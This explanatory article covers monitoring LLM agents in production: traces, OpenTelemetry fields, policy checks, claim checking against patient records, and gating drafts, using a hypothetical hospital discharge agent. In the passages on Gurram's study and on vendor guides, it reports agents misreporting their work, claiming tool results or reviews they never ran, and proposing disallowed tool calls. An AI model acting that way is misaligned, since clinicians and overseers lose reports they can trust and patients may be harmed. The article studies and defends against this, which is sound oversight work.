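# Monitoring LLM agents in production: unsupported claims, disallowed tool calls, cost and latency

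## What an agent in production does and what is recorded

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop: the model chooses a tool, ordinary software carries out the call, the result goes back to the model, and this repeats until the task is complete. Organisations use agents to write records, query databases and answer customers. An agent is in production when people rely on its output for real work. Monitoring means measuring it there continuously, so that a person or software can act on a failure before it does much harm. Monitoring is needed even when an agent has been tested before release, because the same input can produce different outputs. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, ran a clinical agent five times on each of 100 patient readings, and on 17 of them the five runs did not all agree.

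### From request to signature

In a hypothetical hospital, an agent drafts 1,000 discharge summaries a day. A patient's next doctor relies on this summary for the diagnosis, treatment, medication and follow-up plan. Each draft contains about 40 claims (statements that a reader can check individually) and takes about 10 tool calls. All figures for the hospital are invented.

A run is one execution of the agent, from request to final output. It begins when a clinician marks a patient as ready to leave. The hospital's software sends the model an instruction, the patient's identifier and a list of available tools. The model's first reply is a tool call, a structured request such as "get medications" with the patient's identifier as its argument. A policy check outside the model then allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person. If the call goes ahead, software queries the medication database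 and adds the result to the model's next input. Further calls fetch laboratory results, ward notes and earlier admissions. The loop ends when the model replies with a draft and no further tool call. Separate software, called a claim checker, compares each claim in the draft with the sources, and a clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft.

If the model requests one tool at a time, ten tool calls need eleven model calls, and each model call usually includes the text of all the earlier ones. The hospital budgets per decision, which here means per drafted summary. One run normally produces the summary, but a run that times out may have to be repeated, and the cost and delay of both runs then count toward the same decision.

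These figures are close to those of a real system. The agent that Kim and colleagues tested has 21 tools and sorts home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight by urgency. It made an average of 10.1 tool calls per case, with a range of 6 to 24, at a median cost of $0.34 and a median time of 94.5 seconds. Kim and colleagues work for the company that built the agent, and they tested it on historical data. Emergencies took 14.2 calls on average, against 8.7 for readings that needed no action, so a long or expensive run may only mean that the patient's case was difficult.

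### What server monitoring leaves out

Ordinary server monitoring tracks whether a service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. A success code means only that the request completed. An AI feature can therefore fail while every service behind it returns success (Imoh, 2026, *What Is AI Observability?*).

The discharge agent could go wrong in several ways while its run still ends with a success code and the hospital's server dashboard stays green. Its draft might give twice the dose shown on the medication list. The agent might fetch the same blood result nine times before moving on, or try to change a prescription, be refused by the policy check and finish the draft anyway.

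Four signals reveal such failures. The first is the number of unsupported claims, meaning claims that the permitted sources contradict or do not mention. This is the only signal that concerns the draft's content, because a draft with the wrong dose costs as much and takes as long to write as one with the right dose. The second is disallowed attempts, which are tool calls that the agent proposed and the policy check denied. They show what the agent would have done with wider permissions, even if the draft is flawless. The third is cost per decision, which exposes loops and wasted work even when every claim is supported and every call is permitted. A practitioner account from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) ranks cost as the first thing to alert on because, in its author's experience, a sudden rise almost always indicates a bug. The fourth is latency, the time from request to draft,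 which exposes waiting. A slow database or a pending approval may add nothing to the bill and still keep a patient waiting to leave.

### Traces, spans and counters

All four signals come from the trace, the ordered record of every model call and tool call in a run. Each timed entry is called a span. One span covers the whole run, and the spans for individual calls are nested under it. A run with eleven model calls and ten tool calls therefore produces 22 spans. At 1,000 runs a day, the hospital records 22,000 spans, not counting any it adds for the claim checker.

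A counter is simpler. It is a number, with a few labels attached, that software increases each time something happens, such as a denied tool call. CNCF recommends traces for debugging and metrics such as counters for alerting, because traces are too detailed to watch and counters don't have enough detail to explain a problem. A monitoring database keeps a separate series for each combination of label values, so 12 tools and 3 policy verdicts give at most 36 series, however long the agent runs. Adding the run identifier as a label would create at least 1,000 new series every day. CNCF warns that this kind of growth can crash the metrics server, so identifiers belong in the traces.

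The fields also need agreed names, because software from different suppliers has to read the same spans. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring data, publishes these names and their meanings as "semantic conventions". The table compares the hospital's needs with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| What the hospital needs | Where it goes | Use |
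|---|---|---|
| Model version | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | Shows whether the model that answered is the one requested |
| Agent version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Links a change in a signal to a release |
| Tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Cost |
| Tool name | Name of the `execute_tool` span | Counts by tool |
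| Tool arguments | Recorded messages, if the hospital turns them on | Shows which record the agent asked for |
| Policy verdict | A field of the hospital's own | Disallowed attempts |
| Start and end times | Every span | Latency |
| Run identifier | The trace's identifier | Groups the calls of one run |
| Decision identifier | A field of the hospital's own | Adds up several runs for one summary |

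The agent convention has no field for a policy verdict or a decision, so two of the four signals depend on additions that each organisation must design. Token counts are only "recommended", so a library can follow the convention and still omit the figures needed to calculate cost. The input count should already include cached tokens, which the provider has stored from an earlier call, so adding the separate cache figures counts them twice. Model calls have their own convention, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which names each span after the operation and the model.

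### An unfinished standard

OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", so names can change. The software vendor Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider, 1.40 added cached tokens, and 1.41 required the tool span's name to include the tool's name. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the conventions have since left the main collection for a separate repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created in May. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August. The status was still Development on 8 October, according to Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*.

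Adoption of OpenTelemetry continues. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its Claude platform in OpenTelemetry format. Connecting each new agent framework is still slow work for engineers. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents write the connecting code, a tool checks the code's output against the conventions, and engineers review the result.

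Fngi notes that when the standard changes, a dashboard that filters on an old field name can lose part of its data without any error. A count of denied calls would then fall to zero, just as it would if the agent had stopped attempting disallowed calls. Fngi recommends treating field names as a versioned contract, converting them to one form on export and checking regularly that the data is complete. The hospital can easily do this last check by counting traces, since 1,000 drafts should leave at least 1,000.

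### Why the model does not keep its own record

Only a record from the software that executes tool calls can show whether a call took place. A log written by the model would be simpler, but it would be open to the same errors as the draft. For example, a model can write "allergies reviewed" without having called the allergy tool. MLflow's *Monitoring Agentic AI in Production*, a vendor's guide, states that agents that hit an error often produce plausible text instead of an error message. It gives no measurements, but the case for an outside record does not depend on how often this happens.

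A gateway, a server that model and tool calls pass through, can write the record. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that logs each call as a span, with the identity behind it and a status such as completed, error or denied by policy. The gateway doesn't log calls that bypass it, so the hospital would also have to block other routes.

Recording should not slow the agent down. CNCF recommends holding spans in memory and sending them in batches, and accepts that some data will be lost if the tracing system goes down while the agent keeps working. That seems right for debugging, but the loss is harder to accept when a call changes a patient's record. A hospital could reasonably require software to store an audit entry before making any such call.

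### Sampling and patient data

Large deployments often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Suppose that three of the hospital's 1,000 daily runs contain a disallowed attempt and that the hospital keeps a random 5% of traces. The chance of losing all three is 0.95³, or about 86%, so on most days the hospital would have no trace of a disallowed attempt. Snowflake, which sells the storage, warns that sampling leaves gaps just when investigators need the data, and this calculation supports the warning.

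A sampling decision made when a span begins can't take into account how the run will end. The fields that OpenTelemetry recommends having available at that point are the operation, provider, requested model and server. Software that decides after the run can keep every trace with a denied call, an unsupported claim or an unusual cost, plus a random share of the rest for comparison. Counters should cover all runs whichever method is used. With 22,000 spans a day, the hospital has little reason to sample at all.

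Privacy is a better reason to keep less. The messages in a trace contain the notes and results the agent used to write the summary. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages opt-in, warns that they are likely to contain personal data, and lets libraries offer ways to filter or shorten them. CNCF advises removing sensitive content from tool results before they reach the log. But a trace without message content cannot show why a claim failed its check. A workable compromise is to store a pointer to the exact version of each source document and leave the text in the patient record, where access rules already apply. Deleting names does not make a trace anonymous, because the discharge time and sequence of tests may be enough to identify someone.

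### Checks, alarms and stops

A check can prevent harm from an action only if it runs before the action takes effect. A later check can still detect harm, and it can use the whole trace without keeping a patient waiting. The policy check runs before each tool call. The claim checker can run before or after the summary takes effect, depending on whether the hospital holds the draft until the verdicts arrive. The clinician signs before the summary takes effect, but the signature does not cover the tool calls. If the agent books a follow-up appointment while preparing the draft, the booking exists whether or not anyone signs.

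This is why tools that change something need their own checks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computer networks and IT systems, calls for every such action to first pass a gate that the agent cannot bypass. The survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that make changes.

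Operators choose the response to a failed check separately from the check itself. They can use an alarm, which notifies a person who decides what to do, or a stop, which acts automatically. For example, software can end a run after a fixed number of steps, or a circuit breaker can block further calls after repeated failures. Kim and colleagues limited their agent to 15 reasoning turns and 120 seconds per case. CNCF puts such limits ahead of alerts because a tight loop can use up a budget in seconds, before an alert goes out. However, a stop that triggers wrongly leaves a ward without drafts.

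### How to express speed and accuracy

Averages can hide slow runs. If 900 drafts take 40 seconds and 100 take 200 seconds, the mean is 56 seconds, but no clinician waited 56 seconds. The median (50th percentile) is 40 seconds, and the 95th percentile (p95), the smallest value that at least 95% of measurements do not exceed, is 200 seconds.

Measuring the claim checker's accuracy takes more than one number. Suppose that 400 of the day's 40,000 claims are unsupported and the checker flags 360 of them. Its recall, the share of real faults that it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 1,980 of the 39,600 sound claims, its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 5%. The clinicians then receive 2,340 flags, 360 of them correct, so precision, the share of flags that are real faults, is about 15%. Precision can be this low even with a fairly good checker when faults are rare.

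How to obtain such figures in practice is far from settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers to document what practitioners and researchers find missing. It does not test any method itself. They lack trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and ways to set baselines and the thresholds that should trigger action. The report also notes that logs are scattered across distributed systems, that cost tracking tends to miss human labour, and that there is a shortage of "ground truth", data for which someone has already established the right answer. The recall of 90% above assumes that the hospital knows about all 400 unsupported claims. To find that out, someone has to read a sample of the claims that the checker passed.

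## Checking claims against their sources

A claim checker compares the agent's draft with the patient's record. It splits the draft into claims, retrieves passages from the permitted sources, judges each claim against those passages and combines the verdicts into a rate.

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "She started apixaban 5 mg twice daily on 3 March." The record has two entries about apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The ward note of 3 March reads "Plan: start apixaban 5 mg twice daily." The medication chart shows 2.5 mg twice daily, with the first dose on 4 March, because a pharmacist asked for a lower dose after the ward round. The draft therefore names the right drug but gives the wrong dose and start date.

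### Splitting the text

The checker should turn this sentence into three claims:

- The patient started apixaban.
- The patient's starting dose of apixaban was 5 mg twice daily.
- The patient started apixaban on 3 March.

Each claim names the patient and the drug, so it makes sense without the others. In an account of automated checking of scientific claims, the OECD says a claim must be verifiable and not a matter of opinion, and that some definitions also require it to concern a single aspect, make sense out of context and be worth checking. If the checker keeps the sentence whole, it gives one verdict on three facts, and the clinician can't tell from "not supported" which of them to correct.

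Splitting hospital notes into sentences can produce text that is impossible to check, because the notes are full of lists, fragments and instructions. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim checker for patient records and compares two ways of splitting. When a conventional sentence splitter processed summaries written by clinicians, 19.8% of the resulting pieces could be neither true nor false, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as short single-fact statements, the share fell to 0.4%.

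The language model makes other mistakes when it splits a summary into claims. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and said they had shown no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye, though a heart ultrasound cannot detect one. If a checker flags this claim, the clinician ends up looking for an error that the model made when splitting the summary.

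A claim that the splitter drops is harder to notice because it never gets a verdict. If the splitter leaves out the date in the apixaban sentence, the checker assesses only the drug and the dose, and the wrong date goes unchecked. A simple safeguard is to confirm that every number, date and drug name in the draft appears in at least one claim.

### Retrieving passages

Next, the checker looks for passages in the record that could confirm or contradict each claim, so that the hospital doesn't have to pay to send the judge the whole record with each of the 40 claims. A typical record would fit into a current model's input, because the patients whom Chung and colleagues studied had a median of 25 notes of roughly 375 words each, or fewer than 10,000 words in total, but patients with long histories have far more notes.

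VeriFact also splits the notes into single facts. It stores each fact as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each claim, it searches for facts with similar vectors and facts that share the claim's words. Another model then re-ranks the results by comparing each one with the claim. The number of facts that reached the judge mattered more than any other setting. On claims in model-written summaries, VeriFact's verdicts matched those of clinicians 70.9% of the time with 5 facts per claim, 77.3% with 10, 85.3% with 25 and 88.8% with 50. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, but hardware limits prevented testing more.

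Other developers have settled on much smaller numbers. The checker in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* retrieves seven passages for each fact, which gave the best balance in early tests. Its passages are chunks of text and VeriFact's are single facts, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The hospital would have to test settings on its own records to find the right one.

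The apixaban sentence shows why missing passages are dangerous. A similarity search will probably rank the ward note first, because the agent copied its wording from there. If the medication chart doesn't reach the judge, all three claims look correct. The checker should therefore look up doses directly in the medication chart instead of relying on search. The hospital also has to decide which source takes precedence. For dose and start date, it should be the chart, because the chart records what the patient received, while the note records a plan.

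### Judging each claim

The judge compares the claim with the passages and chooses a verdict. In VeriFact, "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim, "Not Supported" means the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means the record does not mention it. Given both apixaban entries, a correct judge marks the first claim "Supported" and rejects the dose and the date.

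Both negative verdicts count as unsupported. Combining them is practical because VeriFact tended to answer "Not Supported" where clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". On summaries written by clinicians, merging the two raised its agreement with clinicians on single-fact claims from about 65% to 79.2%. The distinction is still useful to the person who reads the flag, because a contradicted dose needs correcting, whereas a claim that the record doesn't mention may be true and come from a conversation at the bedside.

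A hospital can choose between three kinds of judge, or combine them.

| Judge | How it reaches a verdict | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the claim and the passages, then writes a verdict and a reason | Paraphrase, and evidence spread over several notes | The verdict can change with the order of the passages or the wording of the instruction |
| Small entailment model, trained to say whether one text follows from another | Scores the claim against a passage | High volume at low cost, with repeatable scores | Long passages, and conclusions that need several notes; it gives no reason |
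| Fixed rules | Extract numbers, dates and identifiers and compare them | Exact values, almost instantly | Unfamiliar formats, and values that belong to a different fact |

Chung and colleagues report a case in which a language model judge changed its verdict when the same seven facts were reordered. The claim was that taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone had caused a patient's altered mental state. One fact recorded that the patient had taken Ambien instead of methadone, and two attributed his mental state to an infection. With the facts in order of relevance, the judge answered "Not Supported" and cited the infection. With the facts in order of time, it answered "Supported" because the patient had taken the Ambien, which doesn't show that the drug caused his altered mental state. Across the whole test, the order made little difference to overall agreement, so an average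 can hide unstable verdicts on individual claims. Running the judge twice with the passages in different orders would expose some of them, at twice the cost.

Fixed rules suit the dose in the example. A rule can compare "5 mg" in the claim with "2.5 mg" in the chart and report a mismatch, without relying on a model that could be misled. It first has to convert both values to one format, because "5mg", "5 mg" and "0.005 g" are the same dose. It must also confirm that both numbers describe the starting dose of apixaban. If the chart also lists another drug at 5 mg, a rule that looks for "5 mg" anywhere in the chart will wrongly pass the claim. It makes sense to use rules for doses, dates and identifiers from structured records, and a language model for the rest.

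More published test results are available for language models than for small entailment models. Every judge in the dataset that accompanies the final VeriFact study is a language model with between 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They come from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, so the results do not cover the strongest models of 2026. A hospital that prefers an entailment model for its price would have to measure the model's accuracy on a sample of labelled claims.

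*Artificial Authority*, an overview of language-model judges in healthcare, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored a clinical summary in 22 seconds, while physicians took about 10 minutes. The model rated each summary on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, but did not check individual claims. A claim checker makes many more calls, but it can run them in parallel, so the delay depends mainly on the slowest call.

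The cost depends mainly on how much text accompanies each claim. If the hospital sends 50 facts per claim and each fact takes 40 tokens, including its date and source, the input is 2,000 tokens per claim, or 80 million a day for 40,000 claims. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the judge costs $80 a day, or 8 cents per draft, excluding splitting, instructions and output.

People can't realistically check this many claims by hand. Clinicians in the VeriFact study spent 1,618 hours labeling each of 13,290 statements three times, or about 2.4 minutes per label. That came to almost 40,000 labels, which is the number of claims the hospital's agent writes in one day.

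### From verdicts to a rate

The last step is to divide the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims checked. Two of the three apixaban claims are unsupported. If the draft's other 37 claims are supported, its unsupported-claim rate is 2 in 40, or 5%.

The result depends on how the checker splits the text. In the VeriFact data, splitting into single facts produced about 2.2 times as many items as splitting into sentences. At that ratio, the same draft would have about 18 sentences, and because both errors are in one sentence, the error rate by sentence would be under 6%. If the errors had been in different sentences, that rate would be 11%, while the rate by claim would still be 5%. A new version of the splitter can therefore change the measured error rate even when the quality of the drafts stays the same. The hospital should record the splitter's version with every verdict and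 run the old and new versions on the same drafts before switching.

The hospital should count claims without a verdict separately. If the judge times out on 5 of the 40 claims, treating them as supported makes an outage look like good quality. The hospital should also report contradicted doses separately, since one wrong dose can do more harm than several unsupported remarks about a patient's appetite.

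The share of claims that the checker flags also differs from the share that is really unsupported. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 5.85% of the day's claims although only 1% were unsupported. If the hospital knows both error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate ≈ (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the example's recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 5%, the result is (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which is 1%. When faults are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate changes this result a lot. If the false-positive rate were 4.5%, the same 5.85% flag rate would give a true rate of about 1.6%. When flags rise, it is therefore worth reading some of the flagged claims before concluding that the agent has become worse.

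### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

VeriFact's main result suggests that software checks a summary more reliably than a clinician does. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that in the NEJM AI study, the system agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5%. The preprint gives 92.7% for VeriFact and the same 88.5% for clinicians.

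Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients to compile two versions of the "brief hospital course", the part of the discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A clinician had written one during normal care, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the other from the notes. Splitting both versions into sentences and into single facts gave 13,290 statements. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) report a final count of 13,070 in the published dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement without knowing whether a person or a model had written the summary. Their majority vote became the ground truth, and other clinicians settled the 478 statements on which all three gave different answers.

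In the preprint, the headline figure of 92.7% is VeriFact's best result on sentences, while 88.5% is the clinicians' agreement on single-fact claims. On sentences, the clinicians reached 84.7%, so VeriFact's lead was larger than the gap between the two headline figures. On single-fact claims, VeriFact reached 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians.

The comparison also favours VeriFact because its verdicts were compared with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while each clinician was compared with another individual. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but two of the three clinicians still match the majority. Pairwise agreement of 88.5% therefore corresponds to about 94% agreement between a clinician and the majority vote. That figure somewhat overstates the clinicians' reliability, because each one's own vote helps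 to form the majority. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to think that VeriFact outperforms a clinician on single-fact claims.

The clinicians agreed far less on the claims that matter most for monitoring, those that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported". For single-fact claims in model-written summaries, agreement was 88.5% overall but 34.0% on this subset. Part of the gap arises because the subset excludes every claim that all three clinicians supported. But if they usually recognised the same faults, many of the remaining claims would have three "Not Supported" votes and agreement would be much higher. A unanimous vote scores 100%, a two-to-one split 33% and a three-way split zero. In every group, agreement on statements with at least one "Not Supported" vote was between 31% and 34%. Together with the 478 three-way splits, this implies that all three clinicians chose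 "Not Supported" for only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402 such statements.

The headline agreement figure is a poor measure of how well VeriFact detects unsupported claims, because most claims in a model-written summary are supported. In the example summary that Chung and colleagues print, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as supported. If that share were typical, a program that marked every claim as supported would reach 90% agreement without detecting any unsupported claims.

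A checker with a score of 93.2% can still miss most unsupported claims. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. At that score, the checker disagrees with the clinicians on 68 claims. If all 68 are unsupported claims that it missed, it found only 32 of the 100, a recall of 32%. If all 68 are false alarms, its recall is 100%. The hospital therefore needs to measure recall and the false-positive rate on a sample with enough unsupported claims. Several clinicians should label the disputed claims, because one person's label is a weak standard when colleagues disagree so often.

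The hospital's own results could also be worse than those in the study. The study's records come from a single Boston hospital, date from 2001 to 2012 and consist mainly of intensive care notes and radiology and cardiology reports. In the preprint, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims, so if it misunderstood a medical phrase, the error could affect all three steps. Clinicians who edit a summary may also add something the patient said at the bedside that isn't in the record. Chung and colleagues expect such edits could lower agreement on single-fact claims from 88.8% towards the 79.2% that VeriFact reached on summaries written by clinicians.

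### Claims about the agent's own actions

Some claims are about what the agent did, such as "Allergies reviewed" or "Follow-up booked for 12 March". To verify them, the checker looks in the trace for a completed call to the right tool, confirms that the call's arguments named the right patient, and compares the result with the claim. For the booking, it should also confirm that the appointment exists in the calendar. A call that the policy check denied or that returned an error does not count as evidence. The hospital has to record tool arguments to make these checks possible.

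*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the method will stay useful longer. Gurram used fixed rules, rather than the usual comparison of the final answer with a reference text, to check whether the agent called the required tools, whether it used the right arguments, whether any changes to data were correct, and whether the values in the answer came from the right tool results.

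On the same 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from the reference text but 5.6% under the fixed rules. It had run no tool in 94% of these traces, and many of its answers passed the word test because they repeated the city or event named in the request. Gurram also compared the rules with the majority verdict of three human annotators and found 18 disagreements. The tool results supported the rules in 16 of them and were ambiguous in the other two. The annotators had seen only the reference texts, which described the task but did not contain the correct answer.

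Gurram then counted how often agents reported a tool's result without having run any tool. The rate ranged from 0% of traces for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3, a small open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These rates come from 2,150 of the traces, 50 to 200 per model, in an experiment that also replaced an argument in the agent's first tool call with a wrong one. GPT-4o had only 50 traces, so its true rate could be as high as 7%. All the rates are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. The judge also flagged almost every trace that the rule did.

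Much of the fault lay in the software around the model. The models wrote tool calls as plain text, and the software accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. It then used the final answer and ended the run, so the tool never ran and the answer contained the result the model had expected. This accounts for 462 of the 469 traces without a tool call among the commercial models. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces with this software and in 93.5% with an interface built for structured tool calls. Gurram suggests using such an interface, stopping the model's output after each tool call, or rejecting any final answer that follows a call that has not run. The hospital can test its own software for this flaw before release by feeding it a reply that contains both a tool call and a final answer.

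Checking that a call completed is not enough either, because the agent may have asked for the wrong thing. In a paired experiment, Gurram ran the same tasks with and without one wrong but valid argument in the first tool call, such as a different patient's identifier. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for the agents to notice the mistake and repeat the call correctly. If the discharge agent fetches another patient's blood results this way, its draft will match the tool's output exactly, and a checker that uses that output as its source will mark every claim as supported. The hospital's checker should instead retrieve the record itself, using the patient identifier from the original request.

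Gurram also tested a simple rule-based monitor that could run beside an agent. The monitor withheld the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It made no model calls and took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it appeared to cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%.

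Most of this improvement came from answering less often. The monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers, and withholding the same share at random would have cut wrong answers to 37.1%. Only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which answers to withhold. That advantage disappeared when Gurram scored 475 of the tasks with the fixed rules. The monitor withheld 186 answers, and the same agent without a monitor had been wrong on 100 of those tasks. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong. Correct answers fell from 144 to 41, though some of the difference reflects variation between runs.

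The number rule performed especially badly, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as values that needed a source. A dose rule in a discharge summary could easily have the same problem. The monitor also missed answers invented without any tool call, because it had no tool results to compare them with. A checker for claims about actions needs to treat a claim as unsupported instead when the trace has no matching call.

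Before relying on any checker that withholds drafts, the hospital should compare it with withholding the same share of drafts at random. Otherwise, a checker that withholds a third of all drafts, regardless of whether their claims are supported, will look like a safety improvement.

### What a claim checker cannot see

A checker examines what the draft contains, so it cannot detect what is missing. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* separates errors of commission, where a summary contradicts its source or invents something, from errors of omission, where it leaves out vital information. If the discharge agent omits apixaban, the draft contains no false claim about it, and the next doctor may not know the patient takes it.

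A draft that leaves out information can score better on the rate of unsupported claims, because it has fewer claims that can fail. In the VeriFact study, the model-written summaries had a median of 164 words and 28 claims, compared with 334 words and 49 claims for those written by clinicians. Chung and colleagues attribute the difference in length to a summarising method that compressed the text heavily. The hospital should therefore track the number of claims per draft alongside the rate. It can also check whether the draft omits information from the record. A fixed rule can require the summary to include every drug on the discharge medication list, every allergy and every pending test result. It is much harder to write a rule for which events of a ten-day stay another doctor needs to know about.

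The checker also treats its sources as true. Patient records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied from one note to the next. If a doctor corrects an error in a new note, the search may still return the old one. Repeated copies of a mistake can also look like independent confirmation. Limiting the search to the current admission would avoid some old errors but would also remove useful history. In one of VeriFact's best configurations, that limit lowered agreement on single-fact claims from 88.8% to 83.6%.

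Once a clinician signs the agent's draft, it enters the patient's record. If the draft contains an unsupported claim, the checker can then cite that draft as support for the same claim at the patient's next admission. The hospital should mark text that came from the agent and require the checker to find support in an independent source, such as a laboratory result or the medication chart.

Finally, a set of true claims can mislead. Suppose the draft correctly reports that the patient's potassium was normal on 1 March but leaves out a dangerously high result from 5 March. The checker finds the first result and marks the claim as supported. Splitting the draft into claims adds to the problem because it removes the order and emphasis that shape how a reader understands the text. "She started apixaban. Her leg swelling went down" suggests that the drug worked, yet each sentence could be true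 even if the swelling went down before the first dose. A clinician who knows the patient may notice these problems, but only by reading the whole draft and not just the flagged claims.

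## Holding a record until its claims are checked

The hospital can use a gate to keep unsupported claims out of the patient's record. The gate is software that holds each draft after the agent writes it and before it can be signed. When a run ends, the gate saves the draft as pending and disables the signature button. It enables the button once it has received the checker's verdicts and dealt with every flagged claim. The section on circuit breakers covers what the gate should do when the checker is down.

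### How often drafts contain errors

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, asked 50 doctors to compare notes with transcripts of the consultations. The notes came from 18 LLM configurations, mostly different prompts or workflows for GPT-4, with 25 notes each. Two doctors read each of the 12,999 sentences on the annotation platform CREOLA, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors found no support in the transcripts for 191 sentences (1.47%). They classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. They also found 1,712 omissions, 286 of them major. All the authors worked for Tortus, a company that sells note-drafting software. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

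Results varied widely around the average. One prompt led to a single major unsupported sentence in 25 notes, while a workflow that extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list led to 25 such sentences.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial ambient scribes that clinics use today, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through the scribes. A language model proposed 13,678 errors in the 565 notes, and a filter for importance left 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled their disagreements. 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one of the 618 findings that survived. The share was 24.8% without invented names, sexes and dates, most of which a hospital record would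 have supplied.

The "one in three" figure depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict panel found errors in 27.8%. When one of the panel's models had to flag anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, the share rose to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools, but they published their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the count.

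The two studies' rates, 1.47% and 31.3%, differ mainly because the first is a percentage of sentences and the second is a percentage of notes. The CREOLA notes had about 29 sentences each, so if unsupported sentences were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. This is only roughly comparable to the audit's 31.3%, because the audit also counts omissions. In the hospital example, where 1% of claims are unsupported, the same calculation shows that 33% of drafts would contain at least one unsupported claim.

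Allergies and medication were the largest group of findings in the audit. In one consultation the clinician allowed two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. All three recorded planned tests as done, much as the discharge agent did with the planned dose of apixaban.

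### Four ways to handle a flagged claim

The simplest response is to delete the claim. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* describes a "Simple" mode that does this. The mode is fast and adds no new text that could be wrong, but Tortus accepts that it may lose some clinical context. Deleting the incorrect dose and date from the apixaban sentence leaves only the fact that the patient started the drug, while deleting the whole sentence removes the drug from the draft.

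Another automated check would probably miss the gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of language-model judge on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had an accurate note and a copy with one planted error. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 (0.5 is chance) at telling the copies from the accurate notes when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The more sensitive of two methods designed to detect omissions caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the accurate ones.

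Deletion also removes true statements that the checker wrongly flags. At the error rates in the earlier example, the gate would delete about two correct statements per draft, and more than five for every unsupported one. If the hospital deletes anything automatically, the gate should list the deleted text for the clinician.

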